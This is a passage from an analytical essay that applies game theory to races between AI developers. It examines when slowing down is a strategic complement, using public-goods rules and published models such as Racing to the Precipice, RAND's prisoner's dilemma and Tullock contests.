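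Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. If so, K is positive, though it may be tiny. But neither extreme allows a second racer to add more danger than the first, so this comparison leaves out the haste that produces a game of chicken.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have asked a similar question about public goods, which benefit everyone whoever provides them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can combine. If safety is the good and slowing is the contribution, they correspond to these values of K:

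| Rule | What determines safety | Danger | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | D(2) = D(1) | D(1)d |
| Summation | The sum of contributions | D(2) = 2D(1) | 0 |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | D(1) = 0 | −D(2)d |

A dike around an island is a weakest-link good because its lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good because one successful team can supply the world. The winner-only danger follows the weakest-link rule exactly. Independent risks lie between weakest link and summation, and haste lies between summation and best shot.

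Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how two people maintaining a shared system respond to each other's effort. Under the weakest-link rule, each matches the other's effort until more is no longer worthwhile. One person does all the work under the best-shot rule. This also happens when efforts add up with diminishing returns, because one person's work makes the other's less useful.

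Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a public good under all three rules, but that the shortfall is smallest with a weakest link and largest with a best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding followed the same ranking in the laboratory.

Real goods are rarely so extreme. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe "weaker-link" goods, where raising the smallest contribution helps most, and "better-shot" goods, where raising the largest does. They liken weaker-link goods to strategic complements and better-shot goods to substitutes, but give an exception.

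In their example, two countries can each provide up to two units of a good at a cost of 2 per unit. The first unit benefits each country by 3. A second adds 1 if the other country provides it but only 0.5 if the same country does, so this is a weaker-link good. But neither country will provide a second unit, because it would cost 2 and add at most 1. The choice between providing nothing and one unit is therefore a game of chicken, in which each country would provide the first unit if it had to but prefers that the other do it. A slowdown could work the same way if one developer's restraint provided most of the available safety.

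### Which rule fits which danger

Loss of control is close to a weakest-link problem if rivals rely on similar methods to control their systems. If those methods don't work, one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and a second adds little danger. Failures with unrelated causes are closer to independent risks. K is positive in both cases, but a modest market effect could outweigh it when the causes are unrelated.

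*Against racing to AGI* lists several catastrophic risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war, and notes that most of them are present even when only the rival races. This would put D(1) close to D(2), as with a weakest link. But to account for these risks, the paper's payoff matrix lowers only the payoff from mutual racing, from 2 to 1, as if a lone racer posed no danger. This reduces K from 1 to 0, so the matrix leaves out the complementarity that the paper's text implies.

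Misuse by outsiders also resembles a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one capable system with poor safeguards. Heal and Kunreuther make a similar point about terrorists, who look for the airline with the weakest security. Misuse by the winner is different, because a company or state that races alone may gain enough power to dominate everyone else, while two close rivals might keep each other in check. D(1) would then be greater than D(2), and one rival would increase the danger by slowing while the other raced on.

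Accidents caused by haste are the best candidate for negative K, but only if a lone racer spends some of its lead on safety. *Against racing to AGI* points out that developing twice as fast halves the time for safety research on systems at each capability level. If one racer can set that pace for the whole industry, most of the harm comes from the first racer, and slowing is a complement. If developers cut corners mainly because a rival is close behind, the second racer does more of the harm.

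These dangers can occur together, and when their probabilities are small, their contributions to K roughly add up. Combining the winner-only and haste figures from the table gives D(1) = 0.15 and D(2) = 0.35, so with d = 10, K is −0.5. In this case, the effect of haste outweighs the complementarity from loss of control, even though a lone racer is already quite dangerous.

### A market that isn't a fixed sum

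Racing can create new markets as well as take customers from rivals. K then includes another term, equal to the market gain from racing when the rival races minus the gain from racing when the rival slows. When rivals compete for a fixed sum, the two gains are equal, so this term is zero.

Suppose racing is worth 1 against a slow rival but only 0.5 against a fast one, because the second racer mostly duplicates the first one's products and drives down prices. With independent risks, G0 becomes 0.09d − 0.5, which turns positive when d is about 5.6. G1 still turns positive at 10, so the game is chicken when d is between about 5.6 and 10. If racing against a fast rival is instead worth 2, perhaps because the leader could permanently shut a slower rival out of the market, the game is a stag hunt when d is between 10 and about 22.

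When the probabilities of catastrophe are small, the sign of K therefore depends heavily on the market. Independent risks of 10% contribute only 0.01d, which is 0.1 when d is 10.

A growing market also makes deadlock possible. In Conitzer's game, each company gains 1 from its own project whatever its rival does. If the expected damage from each project is only 0.25, each company would rather both race than both hold back.

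### A prize that the catastrophe destroys

The calculations so far let a developer keep its market gain even if a catastrophe follows. It would be more realistic to suppose that the catastrophe destroys everything the developer has, including the prize. Let M be the value of a developer's business, including its share of the market when it and its rival do the same thing. Then:

- G1 = D(1)M − [1 − D(1)]w
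- G0 = [D(2) − D(1)]M − [1 − D(1)]w
- K = [2D(1) − D(2)]M

With two equal rivals, the sign of K is the same as before. The prize is now worth less, because a developer enjoys it only if there is no catastrophe. If only the winner's system matters and its risk is 10%, the game becomes a stag hunt when M reaches 9 rather than 10. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the same threshold, where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

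The prize also increases M, so a developer has more to lose as well as more to win. This matters when there are several developers.

### More than two developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of labs that choose how much computing power to put into making their systems more capable. The winner receives a prize, each lab also has its own business, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all the businesses. When one lab slows, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and a reason to slow too. With three or more labs, one lab's slowing also makes each month of lead add more to the others' chances of winning, which gives them a reason to speed up.

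When all the labs are moving at about the same speed and one slows slightly, the others slow in response only if the ratio of the prize to the value of one lab's own business exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. For two labs this threshold is 0, so any prize is enough. It rises to 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan's main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others.

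A simpler example shows how the number of developers can affect the market part. Suppose five developers compete for a fixed prize of 5, which they keep even after a catastrophe. If nobody races, each expects to receive 1. If any do race, each racer has an equal chance of winning the whole prize. A developer that races alone therefore gains 4, while the fifth to start racing gains only 1. Because the gain from racing grows as others slow, the market no longer cancels out of K.

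| Rivals that have slowed | Market gain given up by slowing | Net gain from slowing, independent 10% risks, d = 20 | Net gain from slowing, winner-only 10% risk, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.21 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 1.67 | −0.05 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 2.50 | −0.70 | −2.50 |
| 4 | 4.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

With independent risks, the gain from slowing falls with each additional developer that slows. In the stable outcome, two developers slow and three race, but the example doesn't determine which ones. With two developers and a prize of 2, the same assumptions would give the narrow stag hunt from the first table.

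If only the winner's system matters, slowing is a substitute, meaning that a developer gains less from slowing as more rivals slow. This reverses when the last rival slows, because the developer can then remove the danger by slowing too, which makes slowing worthwhile. The game therefore fails the full complementarity condition, but it meets the weaker one from the bank-run model because the gain from slowing changes sign only once. With five developers, joint slowing is stable only if all of them take part and d is above 40, compared with 10 for two developers.

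Differences between developers make this harder. Varian shows that a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more people with different costs join it, because the one with the highest cost relative to its benefit determines its reliability. In an AI slowdown, that developer could be a laggard whose investors will leave unless it catches up.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

How developers act depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Executives whose views of the danger differ this much may think they are playing different games.

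Suppose that only the winner's system matters and d is 15. One developer puts the risk at 10%, so its gain from slowing together is 0.5 and it sees a stag hunt. The other puts the risk at 5%, so its gain is −0.25 and it sees a prisoner's dilemma. The second developer therefore races whatever the first does. Once the first realises this, it races too, because reassuring the second about its own intentions would not change the second's choice.

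Scepticism has a different effect when haste is the main danger. Suppose d is 10 and one developer believes the figures in the first table, while the other thinks the risks are only 2% with one racer and 10% with two. The sceptic races whatever its rival does, so the worried developer slows. In this kind of game, a developer might benefit from appearing less worried than it is. In a stag hunt, the same pretence would only encourage its rival to race.

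Disagreement can also make a joint slowdown easier. Suppose that d is 15 and both developers think a lone racer creates a 10% risk. One believes that only the winner's system matters, while the other believes that the risks are independent. The second developer sees a harmony game, so it slows down regardless of what its rival does. The first sees a stag hunt, so it also slows down once it knows what the second believes.

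A developer may also think its system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the resulting extra incentive to race the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived difference in safety, so a developer that fears catastrophe more is willing to deploy sooner.

Suppose again that only the winner's system is dangerous and d = 15, but each developer estimates its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 10%. If both race and are equally likely to win, each thinks the overall risk is 7.5%. Slowing alone would raise it to 10%, so G0 is about −1.4. G1 is −0.25, because each developer sees only a 5% risk in racing alone. K is still positive, but both developers believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each thought its own system was as risky as its rival's, at 10%, both would believe they were in a stag hunt.

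The saviour premium exists only if the winner can stop the loser's system from doing harm. If the two systems' risks are independent, a developer that races doesn't make its rival's system safer and only adds a risk of its own.

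## One-shot models of two rivals

Several published models reduce the AI race to a single choice that two rivals make at the same time. In most of them, the race becomes a stag hunt once the danger is high enough, which would make slowing a strategic complement. But calculating K, which the papers don't do, shows that this result depends heavily on how each model represents the danger.

### Safety on a sliding scale

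Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

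A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know about capabilities:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
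|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity between teams makes the race riskier, and adding teams usually does too. A larger µ makes the race safer because capability then matters more, relative to cutting corners, in determining who wins.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is safest when teams don't know their own capability. When every team knows everyone's capability, the race can be more dangerous than when each knows only its own, as in the first row, or safer, as in the last. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is careless only when all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners when a rival is close behind.

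Suppose that capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader is fully safe, the laggard can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8. Its payoff is then about 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. The leader responds by cutting its own safety to get back in front, and the two keep cutting in turn until the leader's safety level reaches 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard stops there because its payoff would be 0.2 whether it overtook or not.

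When safety is a continuous choice, there is no single K to calculate. But in this example, each cut in safety by one rival gives the other a reason to cut too, so the two safety levels are complements over this range.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that the highest score makes winning more likely but not certain. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, the main effect of openness is that rivals with very different capabilities learn how far apart they are and compete less.

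One of their historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind, and the country hurried to build missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

In both models, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. They therefore leave out the case that matters most to people who want a slowdown, in which losing control of AI would be far worse than coming second.

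### When one racer imposes the whole cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include that case in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, so slowing means choosing the baseline pace rather than stopping. In the model, AGI is certain to arrive, and one of the two countries will get it first.

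The country that comes first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, below one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

| Country's own expected payoff | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
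| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the two gains from slowing:

- G1 = c − (0.5 − x)(A − B)
- G0 = −(0.5 − x)(A − B)
- K = c

A country expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, before it counts the danger. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

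If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes when c reaches 2.

| c | R | T | S | P | G1 | G0 | Game | Confidence needed that the rival will slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 20 | 6 | −12 | −16 | −14 | 18 | −2 | Stag hunt | 10% |

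K equals c because one accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost. A country that slows while its rival accelerates avoids none of the danger and gives up some of its chance of being first. G0 therefore stays at −2 however large c becomes, and the game never becomes a harmony game.

The model therefore has no upper dominance region. If each rival observed c with a small private error, racing would be the only choice to survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies for c up to 4. Above that, both outcomes would remain possible.

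Tan objects that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each should take its rival's acceleration as given. But the two models don't really conflict, because Tan's cancellation effect concerns the right-hand column of the payoff table, where the rival accelerates, and RAND's more hopeful result comes from the left-hand column, where the rival slows. They differ on whether a country can still expect its rival to slow.

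One of Tan's remedies is private liability, which makes a developer pay for deploying an unsafe system. In the RAND example, any penalty above 2 on the country that accelerates would make slowing the better choice even if its rival races. The penalty would raise G1 and G0 equally and leave K unchanged. In Tan's own model, the penalty must be twice the cost of the catastrophe.

In an appendix to the RAND report, Abraham and colleagues consider when chicken and harmony might arise, and dismiss the conditions as unrealistic. Their algebra needs some correction, because they list a second-mover advantage, where B is greater than A, as one route to chicken. Chicken requires K, which equals c, to be negative, so it can occur only if acceleration makes the world safer. A second-mover advantage leads to harmony instead. If A is 2 and B is 10, G0 becomes +2, and a country does better at the baseline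 pace whatever its rival does. Elsewhere in the report, they call a second-mover advantage "both plausible and significant", so harmony may be less far-fetched than they imply in the appendix.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries profit from ordinary AI until it does. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, joint slowing can be stable even when c is below 2, provided slow development is more profitable before AGI arrives. With c = 1 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, joint slowing is stable only if a country whose rival is slow earns about 0.11 more per round by slowing than by accelerating. These interim profits also affect K. In the same example, K is negative if accelerating adds at least 0.12 more to a country's profit per round against a slow rival than against a fast one.

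### The probability of doom at which a pause becomes stable

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replaces the fixed cost with a probability of doom, p, which is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Winning with a safe system is worth W. Losing to a rival's safe system costs the same amount, and doom costs D. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither does, nothing happens. The four payoffs are:

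- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD
- P = −pD

The gain from slowing together, G1, is pD − (1 − p)W. Setting it to zero gives the crossover probability of doom, W/(W + D). Below this probability the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. The gain from slowing alone, G0, is −(1 − p)W, which is negative unless doom is certain. K, which equalled c in the RAND model, is pD here, the expected harm from doom.

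The crossover depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. At that point a joint pause is barely stable, because a side should pause only if it is certain that its rival will too. The last column below gives the probability of doom at which a 50% chance of the rival pausing is enough to justify pausing.

| Cost of doom compared with value of winning | Joint pause becomes stable at | Even odds of a rival's pause are enough at |
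|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times | 1% | 2% |

The essay treats the factor of 9 as conservative and the factor of 99 as plausible. It concludes that an agreement could work even at quite low estimates of the danger. This contradicts Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure roughly fits the first row, in which doom is no worse than winning is good.

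A commenter questioned the essay's ratio, writing that doom "just kills everyone", whereas winning could mean using all the resources within reach for one's own values. The commenter added that superintelligence might offer an almost endless life to a leader who expects to die of old age. The essay's author replied that most decision-makers, at least in governments, aren't thinking about life extension. The commenter expected them to start at about the time they took extinction seriously. If so, concern about doom and the temptation to race could grow together, and the crossover might not fall as much as the author hopes.

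Even with the factor of 9, an agreement would be fragile near the crossover. At an 11% probability of doom, each side would have to be 90% sure that the other was pausing. According to the essay, the hard part of a treaty is verification and assurance, and verification would probably need to be good enough to give each side that confidence.

As another comment on the essay notes, the game becomes harmony at high levels of danger if a losing side's misaligned AI can also cause doom. The boundary is easy to work out. Suppose each side's AI is misaligned with probability p, independently of the other's. If the winner's AI is safe, a misaligned loser's AI still causes doom with probability h. Then G0 is (1 − p)(hpD − W), which becomes positive when p exceeds W/(hD). With doom 9 times as bad as winning is good, the results are:

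| Chance h that a misaligned loser's AI causes doom | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% to 100% | Only if doom is certain |
| 50% | 10% to 22% | Above 22% |
| 100% | 10% to 11% | Above 11% |

The stag hunt nearly disappears if the winner can't protect the world from the loser's system. The essay's assumption that the winner can do so strengthens the case for racing, since it means winning with a safe system solves the problem for good. Without that assumption, each side has a stronger reason to slow down unilaterally.

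Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety matter, but found that this makes the race more dangerous. Their result differs because they treat overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels. As the loser's weight rises, a state's own precautions do less to protect it if it wins, so it relies more on its rival's. When states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides count equally, each state chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner counts, unless it would choose full safety anyway. Counting the loser's safety can therefore encourage restraint if a second unsafe system adds to the danger, or free riding if the two sides' safety levels are averaged.

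### When leader and laggard play different games

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other, and a state that pauses can still win. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

A state that pauses is perfectly safe, while one that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% or more. Racing also gives a state a boost, B, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less racing improves a state's odds of winning.

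The paper has four threshold formulas, two for each state. They reduce to two if L is the probability that the state in question loses when both make the same choice:

- It pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

G1 is zero at the lower of these thresholds, and G0 is zero at the higher. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and L is 0.5, which puts the thresholds at catastrophe costs of 1.59 and 8.86. Below the lower threshold both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two they are in a stag hunt, which it calls Trust. Above the higher threshold both pause, which it calls Safe Harmony.

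The two thresholds are far apart because pausing alone achieves little. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%. The pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%, so pausing alone is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be very bad.

Here K is about 0.05 + 0.10C, so slowing is a strategic complement at every cost of catastrophe, C. Racing is also the dominant choice when C is low enough, and pausing is dominant when C is high enough. Neither the RAND model nor the essay has both of these regions. The theorems about global games therefore apply. If each state had a slightly different private estimate of C, both would race when C was below about 2.9 and pause when it was above. A joint pause would be possible from 1.6, but between 1.6 and 2.9 each state's fear that the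 other would not trust it enough to pause would be enough to prevent one.

These thresholds are lower than the essay's. At a 15% risk, the essay's rule requires catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ partly because payoffs are measured from different baselines. When both states pause in this model, each has an even chance of a safe win, so it expects 0.5. Compared with that, winning adds 0.5 and a catastrophe takes away C + 0.5. With this baseline, the essay's rule would put the lower threshold at 2.3. The model's is 1.6 because a state that races alone isn't certain to win.

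The thresholds also depend on the winner's advantage and on σ:

| W | σ | Both race below | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Doubling the uncertainty has a large effect, especially on the upper threshold, because a state that pauses alone then keeps a 32% chance of winning. A pause is therefore easier when it is less clear how to build superintelligence.

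The model uses a single number, s, for both the danger of racing and its speed. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, it would also give a smaller boost in speed, and the game would be a stag hunt from 2.9 to 5.2. In reality, a state might go faster at the same risk, or take risks that gain it little time.

With unequal rivals, the leader and the laggard have different thresholds. The following table keeps W = 1 and σ = 0.1. When both make the same choice, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 raises that to 88%.

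| Lead | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | Always | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

With a lead of 0.1, the range of costs that makes the game a stag hunt narrows to between 2.79 and 4.31. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard follows because it prefers to pause when the leader does. The laggard can do this without trusting the leader, as long as it understands the leader's position.

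With a lead of 0.2, no stag hunt remains. If the harm from catastrophe is set at 2, the leader is in a harmony game and pauses, while the laggard races. The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%, because even a pausing leader beats a racing laggard 62% of the time. If the laggard paused while the leader raced, the chance would fall only to 14.6%. When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this world Subversion.

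The sign of K can differ between the two states as well. In this example it is positive for the leader, but negative for the laggard when C is below about 2.5. In that range, the leader's pause makes racing more attractive to the laggard by giving it a real chance to overtake, so proof of the pause would do harm. Once C passes 3.56, the same proof would be enough to make the laggard pause too.

The game stops being a stag hunt when the lead exceeds about 0.13, or when the leader's chance of winning on equal terms exceeds 79%. So the model supports the idea of a race governed by trust only when the rivals are fairly close. But a larger lead also makes a joint pause the only stable outcome at a lower level of harm from catastrophe, 3.56 instead of 8.86.

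It is unclear whether real states are above or below these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have been rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

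### How much the stag hunt depends on the setup

K is the expected harm in the RAND model and the essay, because both assume that one racer creates the whole danger. K is also the expected harm in the version of Conitzer's game where a second project adds no danger.

The RAND model and the essay also assume that racing shifts a prize from one rival to the other without changing its size. Together these assumptions make T + S equal to 2P, so K reduces to R − P, the amount by which each side prefers joint slowing to joint racing. Slowing is therefore a complement whenever both sides would be better off slowing together, and Chicken is impossible whatever numbers one chooses for the danger and the prize. These models can help determine whether the danger is large enough for a stag hunt, but they can't be evidence that slowing is a complement, because they assume it.

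Roussel and colleagues assume somewhat less, but for equal rivals the danger in their model still works in the same direction. The first racer adds 12.3 percentage points of risk and the second adds 2.7. A racer's safety level is always 0.85, whether its rival is right behind it or has paused.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In their example, suppose one accelerator lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 and two lower it by 5. G1 is then −0.5 and G0 is 1.5, so the game is chicken.

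Having only two players also favours a joint slowdown. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would shrink the range in which pausing is rational. Each state also moves only once, so the model cannot show a state pausing and later resuming. Roussel and colleagues suggest that pausing would remain rational only until further safety work became less beneficial than getting ahead of the rival. A pause that was stable in the one-shot game could therefore break down just as superintelligence came within reach.

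The older model, in which teams choose how safe to be, can produce a game of chicken without any change to its payoffs. Suppose two equally capable teams know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5, and each team can publicly commit to full safety before the race. If both commit, each expects 0.75. If only one commits, the other can win by being very slightly less safe. The winner's AI will very probably work, so the winner gets almost 1 and the committed team gets almost 0.5. If neither commits, they undercut each other until no safety is left, and both get 0.

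Here T, R, S and P are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so K is −0.75. Each team wants the other to commit, but would rather commit alone than have neither do so. Adding luck as Emery-Xu and colleagues do weakens the temptation to leave the commitment to the rival, but doesn't remove it. With their decisiveness parameter at 10, G1 is about −0.04 and G0 about 0.29, so the game is still chicken. A team that commits alone makes the race much safer because its rival no longer has to cut many corners to win. This effect disappears in models where every racer has the same fixed level of risk.

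## Models of competition for market share

In most of the two-player models above, the market prize cancels out of K, because a developer that races gains as much against a slow rival as it avoids losing to a fast one. This may not hold when developers choose how fast to go, because a rival's slowdown can then make extra speed either more or less valuable.

When developers can choose any speed within a range, the best guide to complementarity is a developer's best reply, the speed that maximizes its payoff given its rivals' speed. Slowing is a strategic complement if the best reply rises with the rivals' speed, because the developer then slows when they slow, and a strategic substitute if the best reply falls as they speed up.

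### Two research races with opposite answers

Economists first studied this question in patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay up front for a research programme with a random completion date. A firm that spends more can expect to finish sooner, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, instead had firms pay as they go until one wins, which reverses how a firm responds to its rivals.

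Suppose that the prize is worth 2 and the discount rate, r, is 10% a year. Each firm chooses a success rate, h, where a rate of 0.5 means one success every two years on average. The research costs h², which Loury's firms pay once and Lee and Wilde's firms pay every year. If the rivals' combined rate is a, a firm's expected profit is:

- Loury: 2h/(a + r + h) − h²
- Lee and Wilde: (2h − h²)/(a + r + h)

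The table gives the rate that maximises each profit.

| Rivals' combined rate | Best rate if the firm pays up front | Best rate if the firm pays as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

In Loury's race, a firm's best rate, h, peaks where it equals its rivals' combined rate, a, plus the discount rate, r. If the rivals speed up beyond that point, one of them will probably win first, so a large upfront payment is less likely to pay off. Equal firms are always past the peak, because the rivals' combined rate is at least as high as the firm's own. If that combined rate falls from 1.9 to 0.9, the firm's best rate rises from 0.36 to 0.47.

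In Lee and Wilde's race, fast rivals also end the race sooner, so a firm that spends heavily each year doesn't have to do so for long. If the rivals slow from 1.9 to 0.9, the firm slows too, from 0.83 to 0.73.

Frontier AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they commit to data centres and chips well in advance but pay for staff and electricity as they go. They also keep spending after a rival releases a better model, so much of Lee and Wilde's reason for matching a rival's pace does not apply to them.

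The answer also depends on what the loser gets. Doraszelski (2008) describes a 1989 test by Beath and colleagues. It compares a firm's best reply to a rival that does nothing (the "profit incentive") with its best reply to an infinitely fast rival (the "competitive threat"). In the pay-as-you-go example these are 0.36 and 1, so the firm's best reply rises as its rival speeds up.

Suppose the loser can copy the winner and earn L. The competitive threat falls to 1 − L/2, which is below 0.36 once L exceeds about 1.28. A firm with no rivals would also expect to earn about 1.28 from doing the research itself. If L is higher than this, a firm would rather be beaten than carry on, so it speeds up when its rival slows down, and vice versa. Doraszelski's condition also compares the value of continuing the race with the benefit of imitation. The easier it is to copy a frontier model, the weaker the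 case that slowing is a strategic complement.

No firm can gain a lead in either race, because its past research does not affect its current chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) dropped this assumption in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. They found that a follower drops out if it has no hope of becoming the favourite, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A leader that slows could therefore bring a firm that had dropped out back into the race.

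### Favourites and underdogs

Contest theory offers a simpler model of unequal rivals, the Tullock contest, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. A developer that puts in x against a rival's y expects a net payoff of 100x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of effort raises the first term by 100y/(x + y)², and the developer stops adding effort when this gain equals the unit's cost of 1. Its best reply is therefore x = 10√y − y.

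| Rival's effort | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 81 | 9 |

A firm's best reply rises with its rival's effort as long as the reply is larger than that effort, then falls. A small increase in the rival's effort is therefore a reason for the firm to work harder if the rival is weak, but to save money if the rival is strong.

A favourite and an underdog respond in opposite directions when their rival slows. Suppose the underdog pays 4 per unit of effort. In equilibrium the favourite puts in 16 units and the underdog 4, which gives the favourite an 80% chance of winning. If the underdog slows from 4 to 1, the favourite's best reply falls from 16 to 9. If the favourite slows from 16 to 9, the underdog's best reply rises from 4 to 6. Slowing is therefore a strategic complement for the favourite and a strategic substitute for the underdog,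 as in part of Roussel and colleagues' model.

*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows that a favourite that commits first chooses more effort than it otherwise would, and an underdog that commits first chooses less. In the example, a favourite moving first would commit to 25, and the underdog would give up. An underdog moving first would commit to about 1.6, the favourite would cut its effort to about 11, and both would be better off than if neither had committed first. A laggard may therefore have a commercial reason to announce a slowdown, but a leader has a commercial reason to announce a speed-up, which is a problem for proposals in which the leader slows down first.

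With three or more equal rivals, each has less than even odds of winning, so each responds to less effort from the others by increasing its own. Three equal developers put in about 22 units of effort each. If one drops out, the other two each raise their effort to 25, though total effort still falls from 67 to 50.

Another common model, the logit contest, makes a developer's chance of winning, p, depend on the gap between arrival dates. A small increase in lead raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which grows from 0.16 when p is 20% to 0.25 when p is 50%, then falls back to 0.16 when p is 80%. A rival's slowdown raises p, so it makes speed more valuable for a developer whose chance is below 50% and less valuable for one whose chance is above 50%.

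### Three labs in a takeoff race

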